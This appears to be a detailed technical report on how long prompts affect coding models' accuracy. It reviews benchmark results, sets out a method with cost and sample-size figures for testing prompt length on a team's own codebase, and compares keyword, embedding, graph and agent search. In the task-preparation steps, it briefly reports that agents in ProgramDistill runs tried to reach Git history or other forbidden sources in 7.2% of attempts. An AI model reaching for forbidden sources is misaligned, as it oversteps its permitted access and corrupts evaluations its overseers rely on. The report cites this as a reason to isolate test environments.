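In *LongCodeBench*, Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues (2025) tested much longer prompts. For the LongCodeQA part, they turned closed GitHub issues into 443 multiple-choice questions about 98 Python projects. Each prompt held the project's full code, with files in alphabetical order and the question at the end, much like a cached codebase. They removed every question that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the code. A manual check found that 52 of 54 questions needed real research in the repository.

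| Prompt length in tokens | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 72.6% | 75.2% | 65.5% | 61.9% |
| 64,000 | 73.7% | 71.1% | 69.7% | 65.8% |
| 128,000 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 68.5% |
| 256,000 | 72.3% | 67.7% | 66.6% | 63.1% |
| 512,000 | 78.7% | 68.1% | | 70.2% |
| 1 million | 80.0% | 69.8% | | 40.0% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Most models show no clear decline as prompts get longer, and GPT-4.1 did best on the longest prompts. The two longest prompt lengths have only 47 and 50 questions, so each score at those lengths could be off by about 13 points. Of the four, only Qwen's drop at a million tokens is too large to be chance. Each length also uses different projects, so easier questions about the large projects could hide a real decline.

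Multiple-choice questions can also hide a model's weaknesses. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options and had another model judge the free-form answers. They also wrote new questions about Java and COBOL code, including an internal IBM system and the public program Medicare uses to price hospital services.

Scores fell sharply at every length when the answer options were removed. At 32,000 tokens of Python, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 80.5% to 42.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 77.0% to 53.1%. Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap. If Gemini could answer 53.1% of the questions without options and guessed the rest, it would score 64.8% with them, not 77.0%. The options probably also give the model clues about what to look for, and developers' questions about a codebase don't come with options.

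Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher with shuffled options than in LongCodeBench at all five lengths that both studies tested. The figures therefore don't support the abstract's claim that shuffling the options also causes substantial drops.

Accuracy declines on the longest prompts, which the original format did not show. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, since the example codebase falls between those lengths.

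| Code | With options, 256,000 / 512,000 | Without options, 256,000 / 512,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python projects | 69.2% / 76.6% | 53.8% / 44.7% |
| Java projects | 79.0% / 78.1% | 61.4% / 55.3% |
| COBOL, Medicare pricing | 95.5% / 94.0% | 71.4% / 32.0% |
| COBOL, IBM internal | 90.8% / 93.7% | 52.9% / 52.6% |

Without options, the score fell in all four sets, though only negligibly in the last. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern. With options, both models held steady or improved in most of the sets. The samples are small and the drops vary widely, so these results suggest a loss between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens but don't measure it precisely.

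The Java set is the cleanest test of length because it uses the same 114 questions at every length up to a million tokens. Without answer options, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.9% at 32,000 tokens to 69.3% at a million, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 64.0% to 53.5%. The code came from Elasticsearch, Cassandra, Dubbo and Kafka, well-known projects that the models may have seen in training, which would make the decline smaller than on a private codebase.

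### Connecting code across files

A developer who changes a function needs to know which functions call it, which functions call those callers, and which of them rely on the old behavior. Another OpenAI test, GraphWalks, tests this skill without code. The prompt lists the links in a large network. In the "parents" version, the model names every item that links directly to a given one, much like finding a function's callers. In the breadth-first version, it follows links outward for several steps, so a mistake in one step carries into the next.

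The two versions give very different results in the same million-token prompts. According to Agentpedia, a blog that relayed figures from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on parents and 79.4 on breadth-first search. On breadth-first search, its score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, while Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. These are F1 scores, which are lowered by both missing and wrongly included items. So a leading model of mid-2026 could find direct links almost perfectly at a million tokens but made more mistakes when it had to follow them.

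Tests on real code show the same order of difficulty, though with weaker models. LongCodeU, a 2025 benchmark covering a range of code-understanding tasks, found that performance dropped beyond 32,000 tokens. According to Maharaj and colleagues' summary of its results, models got steadily worse as length increased and had difficulty keeping a coherent picture of the whole program.

In *OctoLong*, Paul, Helm and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters and compared three kinds of long-code test, all with prompts of at most 128,000 tokens. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.2% on LongCodeQA and 64.8% on RepoQA, which asks a model to find a function from a description in words. It scored only 29.9 on the code part of LooGLE V2, which asks about chains of calls between two places in a repository and about the differences between two snapshots. The tests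 are scored differently, so the gap is only approximate, but Paul and colleagues report that other models also did poorly on the call-chain questions.

Accuracy may depend on the number of files in the prompt as well as the number of tokens. Rando and colleagues split the LongCodeQA questions by the average length of the files in the prompt, and Gemini 2 Flash was more accurate on the half with longer files in five of six prompt-length groups. They had expected the opposite, since long files tend to be more complex. One possible reason is that a prompt of a given length contains fewer files when the files are longer, so related code is more often in one place. The largest gap, almost 40 points, comes from a group of only 47 questions split in two, so the pattern needs to be tested on more questions.

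Putting more code in the prompt may also help. In Anthropic's March announcement, a customer that builds the code-review agent Devin Review says a 200,000-token window forced the agent to read large changes in pieces and lose track of dependencies between files. The customer says that with a million tokens, the agent reads the whole change at once and writes better reviews. Anthropic chose the testimonial, and it gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible because a model can't connect two files if it never sees one of them.

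### Producing a change that passes the tests

The other half of LongCodeBench, LongSWE-Bench, tests whether models can fix bugs. Each of its 600 prompts contains a GitHub issue, the files the real fix changed, and enough random files from the same project to reach the target length. The model writes a patch in a single answer, and the patch must pass all of the project's tests to count as a success.

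| Model | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 19% | 15% | 3% | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 25% | 22% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 6% | 5% | | | |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 10% | 6% | 7% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's repair rate fell from 29% to 3% as prompts grew longer. People still cite this as evidence against long prompts, as Grabowski did in October 2026, but the model dates from 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, kept a steady repair rate up to 256,000 tokens. Its rate then fell by half at 512,000 and by more than two thirds at a million. With 100 bugs at each length, both models' declines are much larger than chance would produce.

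The result shows that a longer prompt can hurt repair even when it contains every file the fix needs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the multiple-choice questions hardly changed over the same range of prompt lengths, so a developer couldn't have predicted the steep drop in repair performance from that score.

How well the figures carry over to a cached codebase is less clear, for several reasons:

- The bugs and projects differ at each length, from 12 projects at 32,000 tokens to 7 at a million. Larger projects may simply have harder bugs.
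- The printed prompt puts the issue before the code. As the prompt grows, the issue gets further from the point where the model starts writing. In a cached codebase, the request has to come last, which may be easier for the model.
- The model can't run anything. A coding agent can open a file again, see a failing test and correct its patch.
- The patch has to give line numbers for each change. GPT-4.1 was the best model on the questions and nearly the worst at repair, which could mean that it failed on the format. Rando and colleagues suggest another reason, that newer models are increasingly specialized in certain kinds of task.

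The absolute rates are out of date. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 74.1% on DeepSWE and 53.3% on the main FrontierCode set, two current software-engineering benchmarks. These benchmarks use different tasks, but their scores show that current models fix far more bugs. The published scores don't separate short prompts from long ones, so they don't show how much a long prompt reduces accuracy.

### Which findings still hold in December 2026

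| Older finding | Newest relevant model in the studies above | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models miss stated facts in very long prompts | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Overtaken for this model |
| Following many linked steps gets harder with length | Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Still true in June, with smaller losses than Opus 4.8's |
| Models copy code reliably from anywhere but understand it worse in mid-prompt | GPT-4.1, 2025 | Open for current models |
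| Free-form answers about code get worse past 256,000 tokens | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Open for current models |
| Repair rates collapse with length | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Open for current models |

The strongest models now on sale, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, are all newer than any score in this table. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Judging by the trend, these three models are unlikely to recall facts much worse than GPT-6 Astra or Opus 4.6.

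Buyers also can't use OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents to compare the two companies' September models on recall in long prompts. In its table for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI left the Claude and Gemini columns blank for MRCR v2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has only one test under "Long context", ProgramBench, and includes neither MRCR v2 nor GraphWalks.

Anthropic's advice is also inconsistent. In March 2026 it told customers that they could load an entire codebase and use it directly because Opus 4.6 had such good recall. Its prompt-caching guide still suggests that coding assistants keep only relevant sections or a summary of the codebase in the prompt. Anthropic supported the March advice with the MRCR v2 score and customer testimonials, which don't show that a model edits code as well with 300,000 tokens in its prompt as with 20,000.

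A current top model will probably find what a developer asks it to look up in a codebase of that size. Its edits and its answers to questions that require tracing behavior through several files deserve more checking, and the project's tests can catch errors in the edits. Only a test on the codebase itself can show how much accuracy the model loses there.

### Why accuracy falls as the prompt grows

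Researchers usually attribute models' errors in very long prompts to the position of the relevant text, distraction by other text, or the number of steps a task requires. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

#### Position

Studies have found that accuracy can depend on where the relevant material is in the prompt, but they disagree about which position is worst. *Lost in the Middle* found that models did worst when that material was in the middle. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, accuracy was lowest when the relevant function was 60% to 80% of the way through the prompt. Maharaj and colleagues put the code needed for an answer at the start, middle or end, and most of their five open-weight models did worst when it was at the start.

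The position of the code affected accuracy most clearly when IBM's small Granite 4 model read 64,000 tokens of COBOL. Without answer options, it was right 15.6% of the time when the relevant code was at the start, 35.6% in the middle and 62.2% at the end. These percentages match 7, 16 and 28 correct answers out of 45. At 128,000 tokens, the much larger Llama 3.1 405B scored 40%, 47% and 60% in the same positions on COBOL, and 53%, 59% and 64% on Java.

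The best current model averages 100.0% recall in prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, so where information sits in the prompt can have little effect on its recall. Position may still affect understanding, but the studies on this cover only older or smaller models.

If models read code less accurately when it is far from the question, a cached codebase is badly placed, because it comes before the session history and the question. Štorek and colleagues repeated the question before and after the code to help the models attend to it, but a developer can't put each new question before the code without losing the cache.

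Having the agent reopen a file before editing it partly solves this problem, because the tool output puts the file near the end of the prompt. Reopening is already a good idea because the earlier copy may be outdated. Placing the most frequently edited files last also helps at first, but they get farther from the end as the history grows.

#### Distracting text

Text that has nothing to do with the question seems to do little harm by itself. Maharaj and colleagues added an irrelevant piece of code at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and most models' scores hardly changed with its position. Llama 3.1 405B's results don't support their conclusion that models are vulnerable to irrelevant information. With the extra code in a 128,000-token Java prompt, it scored 76% to 78% with answer options and 49% to 54% without, compared with 76% and 47% in the ordinary test at that length. This is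 a weak test, though, because the prompt was already full of unrelated code.

Text that resembles what a model is looking for is more likely to mislead it. MRCR v2 is difficult because the prompt contains eight nearly identical requests, and in March 2026, models that all accepted a million tokens still scored differently on it. In the experiment with outdated facts described earlier, an old version of a fact in the history also misled all three models.

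Real codebases are full of near-copies, such as old API versions, tests that restate the functions they test, and several classes with a method of the same name. Štorek and colleagues used unrelated functions as filler and expect accuracy to be worse with related ones, but they didn't test this. Until someone measures it on current models, leaving dead code and superseded versions out of the prompt is sensible for accuracy as well as cost.

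#### Many dependent steps

A task that requires several things to go right magnifies small losses. If a model gets each of k steps right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task with probability

p^k

Suppose a bug fix takes ten such steps, including finding the function, understanding its inputs, checking the callers and writing each changed line correctly. A repair rate of 29% corresponds to getting each step right 88% of the time, and a rate of 3% corresponds to 70%. So a moderate loss of reliability per step is enough to lower Claude 3.5 Sonnet's repair rate from 29% to 3%. The number ten is only illustrative, and real steps aren't independent, since an early mistake often spoils later steps.

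This explains much of the pattern in the evidence. Accuracy on single four-option questions hardly falls as prompts get longer, while accuracy on repairs falls sharply. Mythos 5 finds direct links almost perfectly at a million tokens but does much worse when it has to follow them. SemTrace scores drop sharply because one wrong list entry fails the whole function. When Štorek and colleagues scored each entry separately, they found a gradual decline.

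The formula shows why the same small decline in p can be invisible in one test and disastrous in another, but it doesn't explain why p falls in longer prompts. It also gives a reason to let an agent run tests after each edit, because they can catch an error before the next step builds on it.

#### Too little practice

A fourth possible cause is that models have trained on few texts in which distant parts depend on each other. Paul and colleagues measured this dependence in the last 8,000 tokens of long training texts by counting the tokens that a model predicts much better from the full text than from only the preceding 2,000 tokens. In ordinary repositories, these were 1.8% of the total. The share was 7.1% in texts the researchers built by following function calls to their definitions, up to ten steps deep and into other projects' code.

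They trained two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens each. One got a mix in which 12% of the tokens were the new linked code, and the other a standard mix for extending a model's window. The first scored about three points higher on all three long-code tests:

| Test | Mix with linked code | Standard mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LooGLE V2, code part | 29.9 | 26.4 |
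| LongCodeQA | 65.2 | 62.2 |
| RepoQA | 64.8 | 61.6 |

The standard mix also had more books and fewer academic papers, so the linked code may not explain all of the gain. The gain is modest, and the model is much smaller than the ones developers pay for. But because the two versions are the same size and were given the same prompts, the difference between them comes from training. Some of the loss in long prompts therefore depends on the particular model, and better training can reduce it. OpenAI's MRCR v2 scores rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in six months, which suggests that this can happen quickly for recall.

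## Testing the effect of prompt length on your own codebase

Most published accuracy results come from other people's code and from models that companies have since replaced. A team can measure the effect on its own code by having a model redo past changes with prompts of different lengths. The goal is to find the effective context length, which Jarmak (2026) defines in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* as the longest assembled prompt at which a model still meets a set reliability threshold on a defined workload. Each measured length applies to one model, with its settings, doing one kind of work.

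The team should write the threshold down before it sees any results, for example "at least 55% of the changes pass their tests".

### Separating length from difficulty

You can't isolate the effect of prompt length by comparing it with success in old session logs, even though that would be cheaper than running new tests, because harder tasks also tend to produce longer prompts.

Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in six Java projects for *WITNESSGYM* and asked coding agents to write a test that exposes each one. Every bug was in code that an existing test ran. The researchers hid that test from the agents and counted the functions it ran. For one type of bug, Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases where the hidden test ran at most 40 functions and 52% of cases where it ran more than 120. The paper calls this count the length of the execution context. It measures how much of the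 program is involved in triggering the bug, not the length of the prompt.

Half of the runs had a list of those functions in the prompt. Success fell as the count rose, with or without the list. In a larger sample covering all the bug types, the list raised success by 2.2 to 4.7 points, depending on the agent.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramDistill*, removed between one and eight features from web applications, each depending on the one before, and asked nine models to restore them. Between one feature and eight, the typical prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens per call and the success rate fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. The researchers then grouped the runs by average prompt length:

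| Average prompt per call | 1 feature | 4 features | 8 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000–80,000 tokens | 82.6% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| 80,000–120,000 tokens | 77.0% | 39.5% | 22.5% |
| 120,000–200,000 tokens | 54.5% | 33.3% | 23.1% |

Among runs with similar prompt lengths, success still fell by 31 to 58 points as the number of features rose. Success on one-feature tasks also fell as prompts got longer, but a struggling agent makes more calls and builds up a longer history, so difficulty may have caused some of the long prompts. When Kim and colleagues compared runs of the same task, longer prompts were weakly correlated with higher scores (0.11).

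This doesn't prove that length is harmless, because the agents' own behavior determined the prompt lengths and the table stops at 200,000 tokens. To measure the effect of length, the team has to set the lengths itself and run the same tasks at each one.

### Preparing the tasks

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) shows how to turn past work into tasks, using merged pull requests from three Python projects. For each task, the agent started from the commit before the pull request and received the pull request's description as its instructions. Khatri then used the pull request's own tests to check whether the agent had succeeded. The study included only pull requests that added or changed tests, touched several files or more than 50 lines, and needed no outside credentials or services.

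The team then needs to do the following for each task:

1. Run the tests on the old commit. At least one must fail there and pass after the real change. Tests that pass both before and after show whether the agent broke something else.
2. Apply the real change and run the tests again. If they fail, the test environment is at fault. Yang and colleagues found that the real fix failed in their environment on 11 of 304 tasks.
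3. Hide the new tests, delete the later Git history and block network access. In the ProgramDistill runs, agents tried to reach Git history, the application's public source code or another forbidden source in 7.2% of attempts.
4. Try the task once or twice with the shortest and the longest prompt, and drop it if the model always fails at both. Such a task costs money and reveals little about length.

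The team should discard the results of these trial runs and run the remaining tasks again. Otherwise luck in the trials would affect the final score. For example, if the team kept only tasks that the model had solved with a short prompt, some of those passes would be lucky, and reusing them would make the longer prompts look worse than they are.

The trial runs also need to use the model that the team plans to deploy. Khatri tested Claude Code and Codex on 15 of the same tasks, and six were borderline (solved only some of the time) for one agent but not the other.

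### Building the prompts

The shortest prompt contains the files the real change edited, plus any others a developer would have to read to make it. The longer prompts add more files from the same old commit. A team can pick these at random, as Rando and colleagues did, rather than by keyword ranking. If it shuffles the remaining files once per task and keeps that order, each longer prompt contains everything in the shorter ones.

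The added text should be the project's own code, because padding the prompt with unrelated text would probably understate the loss. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a retrieval test in which accuracy stayed at 100% with moderately similar decoys, but the model got none of 15 answers right when all 50 decoys were easy to confuse with the target. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) found that a small Qwen model did worse when a prompt of the same length contained more distracting text. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) also excludes padding that contains the answer. For code, using only files from the old commit excludes most such padding.

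To test the effect of position, the team can follow *Hidden in the Haystack* (2025), which inserts the needed material at different places in a fixed length of distracting text. The table gives the cost of a full test with the example codebase on Claude Opus 5.5, with 40 tasks, three runs per task and 40 requests per run.

| Condition | Tokens of code | Cost per run | Cost of 120 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
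| Needed files only | 20,000 | $1.02 | $122 |
| Needed files plus others | 100,000 | $2.04 | $245 |
| Needed files plus others | 200,000 | $3.32 | $398 |
| Whole codebase, usual order | 300,000 | $4.60 | $552 |
| Whole codebase, needed files first | 300,000 | $4.60 | $552 |
| Whole codebase, needed files last | 300,000 | $4.60 | $552 |

The total is about $2,400. A team that only has to choose between a selection and the whole codebase can skip the middle lengths and the position tests, which lowers the cost to $674.

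Everything else should stay the same across conditions, including the model version, reasoning settings, tools and time limits. The team should ideally mix the conditions over the same days, in case the provider changes the model during the test. For each run, the team should save the exact prompt and record whether the tests passed, the token counts, the cost, the time taken and the longest prompt the agent reached. The saved prompt matters because, as Jarmak warns, an agent program may silently cut off text at its own limit, which would look like a weakness of the model.

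### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose the model makes 60% of the changes correctly with the needed files only, and the team wants to know whether the whole codebase lowers this to 50%. A common standard is 80% power, which means that if the fall is real, the test will detect it four times out of five. The usual 5% risk of a false alarm applies as well. If every run were independent, each condition would need

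2.80² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.10² ≈ 385 runs

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% risk of a false positive, and 0.84, for the 80% power. *Identical Runs, Different Results* gives a shortcut, 16 times the variance divided by the square of the gap, which comes to 392.

Running 40 tasks ten times each gives 400 runs, but they aren't independent, because a hard task tends to fail every time. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 36 tasks 13 times each, for 468 pairs of runs per model. After correcting for repeated tasks, it estimated that those pairs gave as much information as 38 to 195 independent pairs, depending on the model and the measure.

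Pairing makes better use of the tasks. The team compares each task's result with the long prompt to the same task's result with the short one, so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) gives the smallest difference that a paired test can detect with 80% power:

2.80 × s / √n

Here n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the per-task differences. With one run per condition, each difference is 1, 0 or −1, and s² is the share of tasks whose result changes minus the square of the average fall. The table uses the value of s for an average fall of 10 points.

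| Share of tasks whose result changes | Tasks needed to detect a 10-point fall | Smallest fall that 40 tasks can detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 385 | 31 points |
| 30% | 228 | 24 points |
| 20% | 149 | 19 points |

The 50% row is the case where results in the two conditions are unrelated, so pairing helps only to the extent that the same tasks pass in both. The lower rows are in line with other estimates. Khatri calculated that detecting a 10-point effect takes about 120 to 200 tasks. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a planned experiment with 144 tasks, an average of two starting states per task and three runs per condition, which is expected to detect effects of about 8 to 10 points.

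Repeated runs are still worthwhile because a single run depends partly on luck. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied somewhat at a temperature of zero, which is meant to make a model's output repeatable. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 5 points on 40 tasks.

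In one of Jarmak's comparisons, one setup led another by 0.054, including a 0.300 lead on one task. When Jarmak ran each setup three times, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared.

In Khatri's simulation with 17 tasks, going from three runs to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. This suggests that extra repeats help with small samples, although Khatri concludes that they barely help. Adding tasks is still the better use of money for a team that has more of them, because repeats can't reduce the variation between tasks.

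### What a team with 40 tasks can conclude

Suppose a team runs 40 tasks once with each prompt, and 12 of them give different results. Eight pass only with the short prompt and four only with the whole codebase, so putting the whole codebase in the prompt lowers the pass rate by 10 points. McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose results changed, gives a 39% probability of a split at least this uneven by chance alone. For a split of ten to two, a 20-point fall, the probability is 4%. The team could therefore detect a collapse like the one Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed on bug repair in 2025, but would usually miss a 10-point loss.

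A result of "no difference" is just as uncertain. If 30% of the tasks change outcome between prompt lengths, the 95% interval extends about 17 points on either side of the measured difference. The team can say that the model did not do drastically worse on long prompts, but not that it works equally well. It also can't say whether the effective context length is 200,000 or 300,000 tokens, because the error in each success rate is larger than the likely difference between the two rates. If the team runs each task several times, it should average those runs first so that each task still counts once.

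Cost is easier to measure than accuracy. Yang and colleagues estimate the standard error of an agent's average cost at 3% to 4% with 201 tasks, which corresponds to 7% to 9% with 40 tasks. That is precise enough to distinguish a $1.02 session from a $4.60 one.

For measuring accuracy, a larger test with only two conditions is better value than the full table of six conditions with 40 tasks. Running 200 tasks once with only the needed files and once with the whole codebase would cost about $1,120, less than half as much. If 30% of the tasks have different outcomes in the two runs, the test could detect a fall in accuracy of about 11 percentage points. A team that doesn't have 200 suitable code changes can add new ones each month as developers merge them.

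Once the data are good enough to show where accuracy drops, Jarmak recommends basing the prompt length limit on the kind of task the model handles worst, among those that must stay reliable, and leaving a margin that depends on how serious a failure would be. Questions about the code and edits to it may need different limits. The team has to repeat the test when it changes the model.

### Conditions that share a cache

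If you run the conditions side by side, some can look cheaper than they are, because runs whose prompts start with the same text can share one cache write.

Yang and colleagues found this error in their own tests of adding retrieved code to prompts. The added code raised costs by 8% according to the server's token counts, but by 29% when they ran each condition alone on a fresh server. The increase was 36% when they kept the original runs but stopped counting cache reads of text that another condition had stored. These reads made up only 3.7% to 6.7% of the prompt tokens in the affected conditions, but a fresh token in this comparison cost ten times as much as a cached one.

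A length test is especially prone to this error because each longer prompt can start with all of a shorter one. If another run has just stored the first 200,000 tokens of the codebase and the server finds that entry, the code in the first request on Opus 5.5 costs $0.54 instead of $1.50. The answer also starts sooner, so the recorded times are wrong too.

The simplest way to prevent this is to put a short random identifier at the top of the prompt, before the instructions and the code. The identifier should differ between runs but stay the same within each run. The server can then reuse a run's own earlier requests, but the only thing it can reuse from other runs is the tool definitions. Each run therefore includes the cost of its own cache write, as assumed in the table of conditions.

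To check that this works, the team can look at the first request of each run, which should show almost no cache reads. If a test has already finished without identifiers, the team can recalculate the costs from the saved prompts. For each request, only the opening text it shares with the previous request in the same run counts as cached, and the rest counts as new. Colleagues who share one cached copy of the codebase will pay less than these figures.

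## Choosing between the whole codebase, search and retrieved excerpts

In a length test, the short prompt holds the right files because the team looked up which files the real change edited. In daily work nobody has that list, so the usefulness of 20,000 tokens of code depends on the method used to pick them. A prompt with the whole codebase always includes the needed files, but the cheaper methods can miss one, and the agent then either makes extra calls to find it or answers without it.

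### Retrieval by keyword, embedding and code graph

Keyword retrieval ranks files by the words they share with the request. The usual formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight, so a bug report that mentions `reset_index` brings up the files that contain that name. Keyword retrieval does badly when the request and the code use different words.

Embedding retrieval, or semantic search, finds code whose meaning is similar to the question's. A program cuts the code into chunks, an encoder model turns each chunk into a vector, and an index stores the vectors. The encoder then turns the question into a vector, and the program returns the chunks with the closest vectors. A search for "where do we handle authentication?" can therefore find a function that never uses the word "authentication". *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues,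 2026) describes three problems with using this method on code. Chunking can split a function or separate a class from its methods. Finding a class's parent takes an exact name, but the index returns approximate matches. In a large project, many passages use similar words, so the right one may get lost among them.

How well keyword retrieval and embeddings find the right file depends on the wording of the request. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Python library pandas. When a description of a change stated the faulty behavior in the code's own terms, keyword retrieval ranked the right file first and embeddings ranked it seventh. The change's original title contained "DOC" and "docs", which pulled keyword retrieval toward documentation files. With that title, keyword retrieval ranked the right file eighth and embeddings ranked it first.

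Xue and colleagues found that much of the large lead embeddings usually have in code-search benchmarks came from how researchers set up the comparison, for instance by cutting files into small chunks for BM25, which works better on whole files. They tested with 1,265 descriptions of changes to ten Python projects. Scores in the table range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the files edited in the real change appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

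| Source of the descriptions | Embeddings | Keywords | Keywords plus guessed names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curated bug reports | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Pull requests, 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| Pull requests, 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Pull requests, 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

For the last column, a language model read the description and, in a single call, guessed function names, file names and error terms, which the program added to the query. Keyword search then matched or beat embeddings. Its lead over embeddings is statistically clear only for the curated reports, and the model may have known these famous projects from its training, so a private codebase could gain less. Merging the keyword and embedding rankings by a fixed rule beat either one alone, including on 539 queries held back for a final test. The researchers' attempts to predict which method would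 suit a given query all failed.

Code graphs can help find relevant code that looks nothing like the bug report, such as the caller of a broken function, which keyword and embedding searches would rank low. A graph links files, classes and functions by relations such as "contains", "imports", "inherits from" and "calls". According to Tao, Li and colleagues' survey *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), most systems first find a few starting points by keyword or embedding, then follow the links outward and drop the least relevant results. Building the graph takes a parser and often other analysis tools for each programming language, so a method that works for Python may not work for another language.

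Many developers already have a language server in their editor, the program behind "go to definition" and "find references". *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, a 2026 paper, describes the trade-off between a language server and plain text search. Text search finds every match, including those in comments and unrelated code, and the agent often uses more tokens to read the surrounding lines. A language server returns only the real references, but it has to run and index the project, and it responds more slowly as the project grows.

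### Agent search with ordinary file tools

In agent search, the model searches the code with ordinary commands such as `grep`, which finds the lines that contain a given text. This needs no index, always reads the current version of the code, and works on whole files instead of chunks. The search runs on the developer's machine, so only the output uses tokens, but that output can be long and stays in the history for the rest of the session. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) points out that an agent that starts with poor context can make up for it by using more tool calls, tokens and time on search.

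*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) measured how much of the necessary code that agents find. The study collected 1,136 tasks from 66 projects in eight programming languages, and experienced developers marked the code that someone would have to read to solve each one. It then recorded what five agents, all using GPT-5, looked at on 500 of the tasks.

| Agent | How it finds code | Needed lines it found | Share of its lines that were needed | Tasks solved |
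| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mini-SWE-agent | plain shell commands | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | embeddings | 46.1% | 31.8% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | special file tools | 47.6% | 22.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | special file tools | 47.2% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | code graph | 58.4% | 19.5% | 51.2% |

The agent with plain shell commands found more of the needed lines than any other agent, and the researchers conclude that developers may be over-engineering their retrieval tools. However, the last column shows that three of the four elaborate agents solved more tasks. The largest lead was four points, which could be chance with 500 tasks.

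The choice of model mattered more. With mini-SWE-agent, the share of tasks solved ranged from 36.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 53.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a smaller test of 96 tasks, Xue and colleagues also found that the model made more difference than the search tool.

ContextBench also gives the best argument for loading everything. Even the most thorough of the five agents missed about 40% of the needed lines, while a prompt with the whole codebase misses none. But most of that prompt is code the task doesn't need. The developers marked an average of about 460 lines in four files as needed for each task. At 10 tokens per line, that is 4,600 tokens, or 1.5% of a 300,000-token codebase. Ordinary fixes probably need less, because the researchers chose tasks with large and scattered edits.

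Finding the right code also doesn't guarantee a correct fix. In ContextBench, agents often opened the right code but left it out of what they used for the final patch. CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026), from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes the same problem in a codebase of several million lines. Agents often had the right files but failed to connect the changes between them, or misjudged how far the problem reached. The engineer who ran the tests had assumed that an agent with the right files would produce the right fix. It isn't clear that a longer prompt would help with these failures.

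#### Handing the search to a second agent

Some agents keep search output out of the main history by having a sub-agent search and report back a short result. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared this design with an agent that used an embedding index and could also open files. With four models answering questions about whole repositories, the agent with the index got 65.2% right and the one with the sub-agent got 46.2%. The agent with the index also cost less than half as much per correct answer.

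The study found that 41.8% of the sub-agent design's failures happened at the hand-off between the two agents. Most of these ended in a fluent, confident answer that was wrong. The study doesn't include an agent that runs `grep` and reads the results itself, so it is stronger evidence against delegating the search than against searching. If a sub-agent does the searching, it seems safer to have it return file names and line numbers so the main agent reads the code itself.

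*Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) found the opposite, with `grep` ahead of embedding search in its comparisons. Its test questions were about long chat histories full of names and dates, which favor exact matching, and the paper doesn't claim that `grep` wins in general.

### The case for an index

Cursor makes the strongest commercial case for embeddings. In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Heule, Jia and Jain compared Cursor's agent with and without semantic search, keeping `grep` in both versions. On the company's own set of questions about codebases, semantic search raised accuracy by 12.5% on average, and by 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model.

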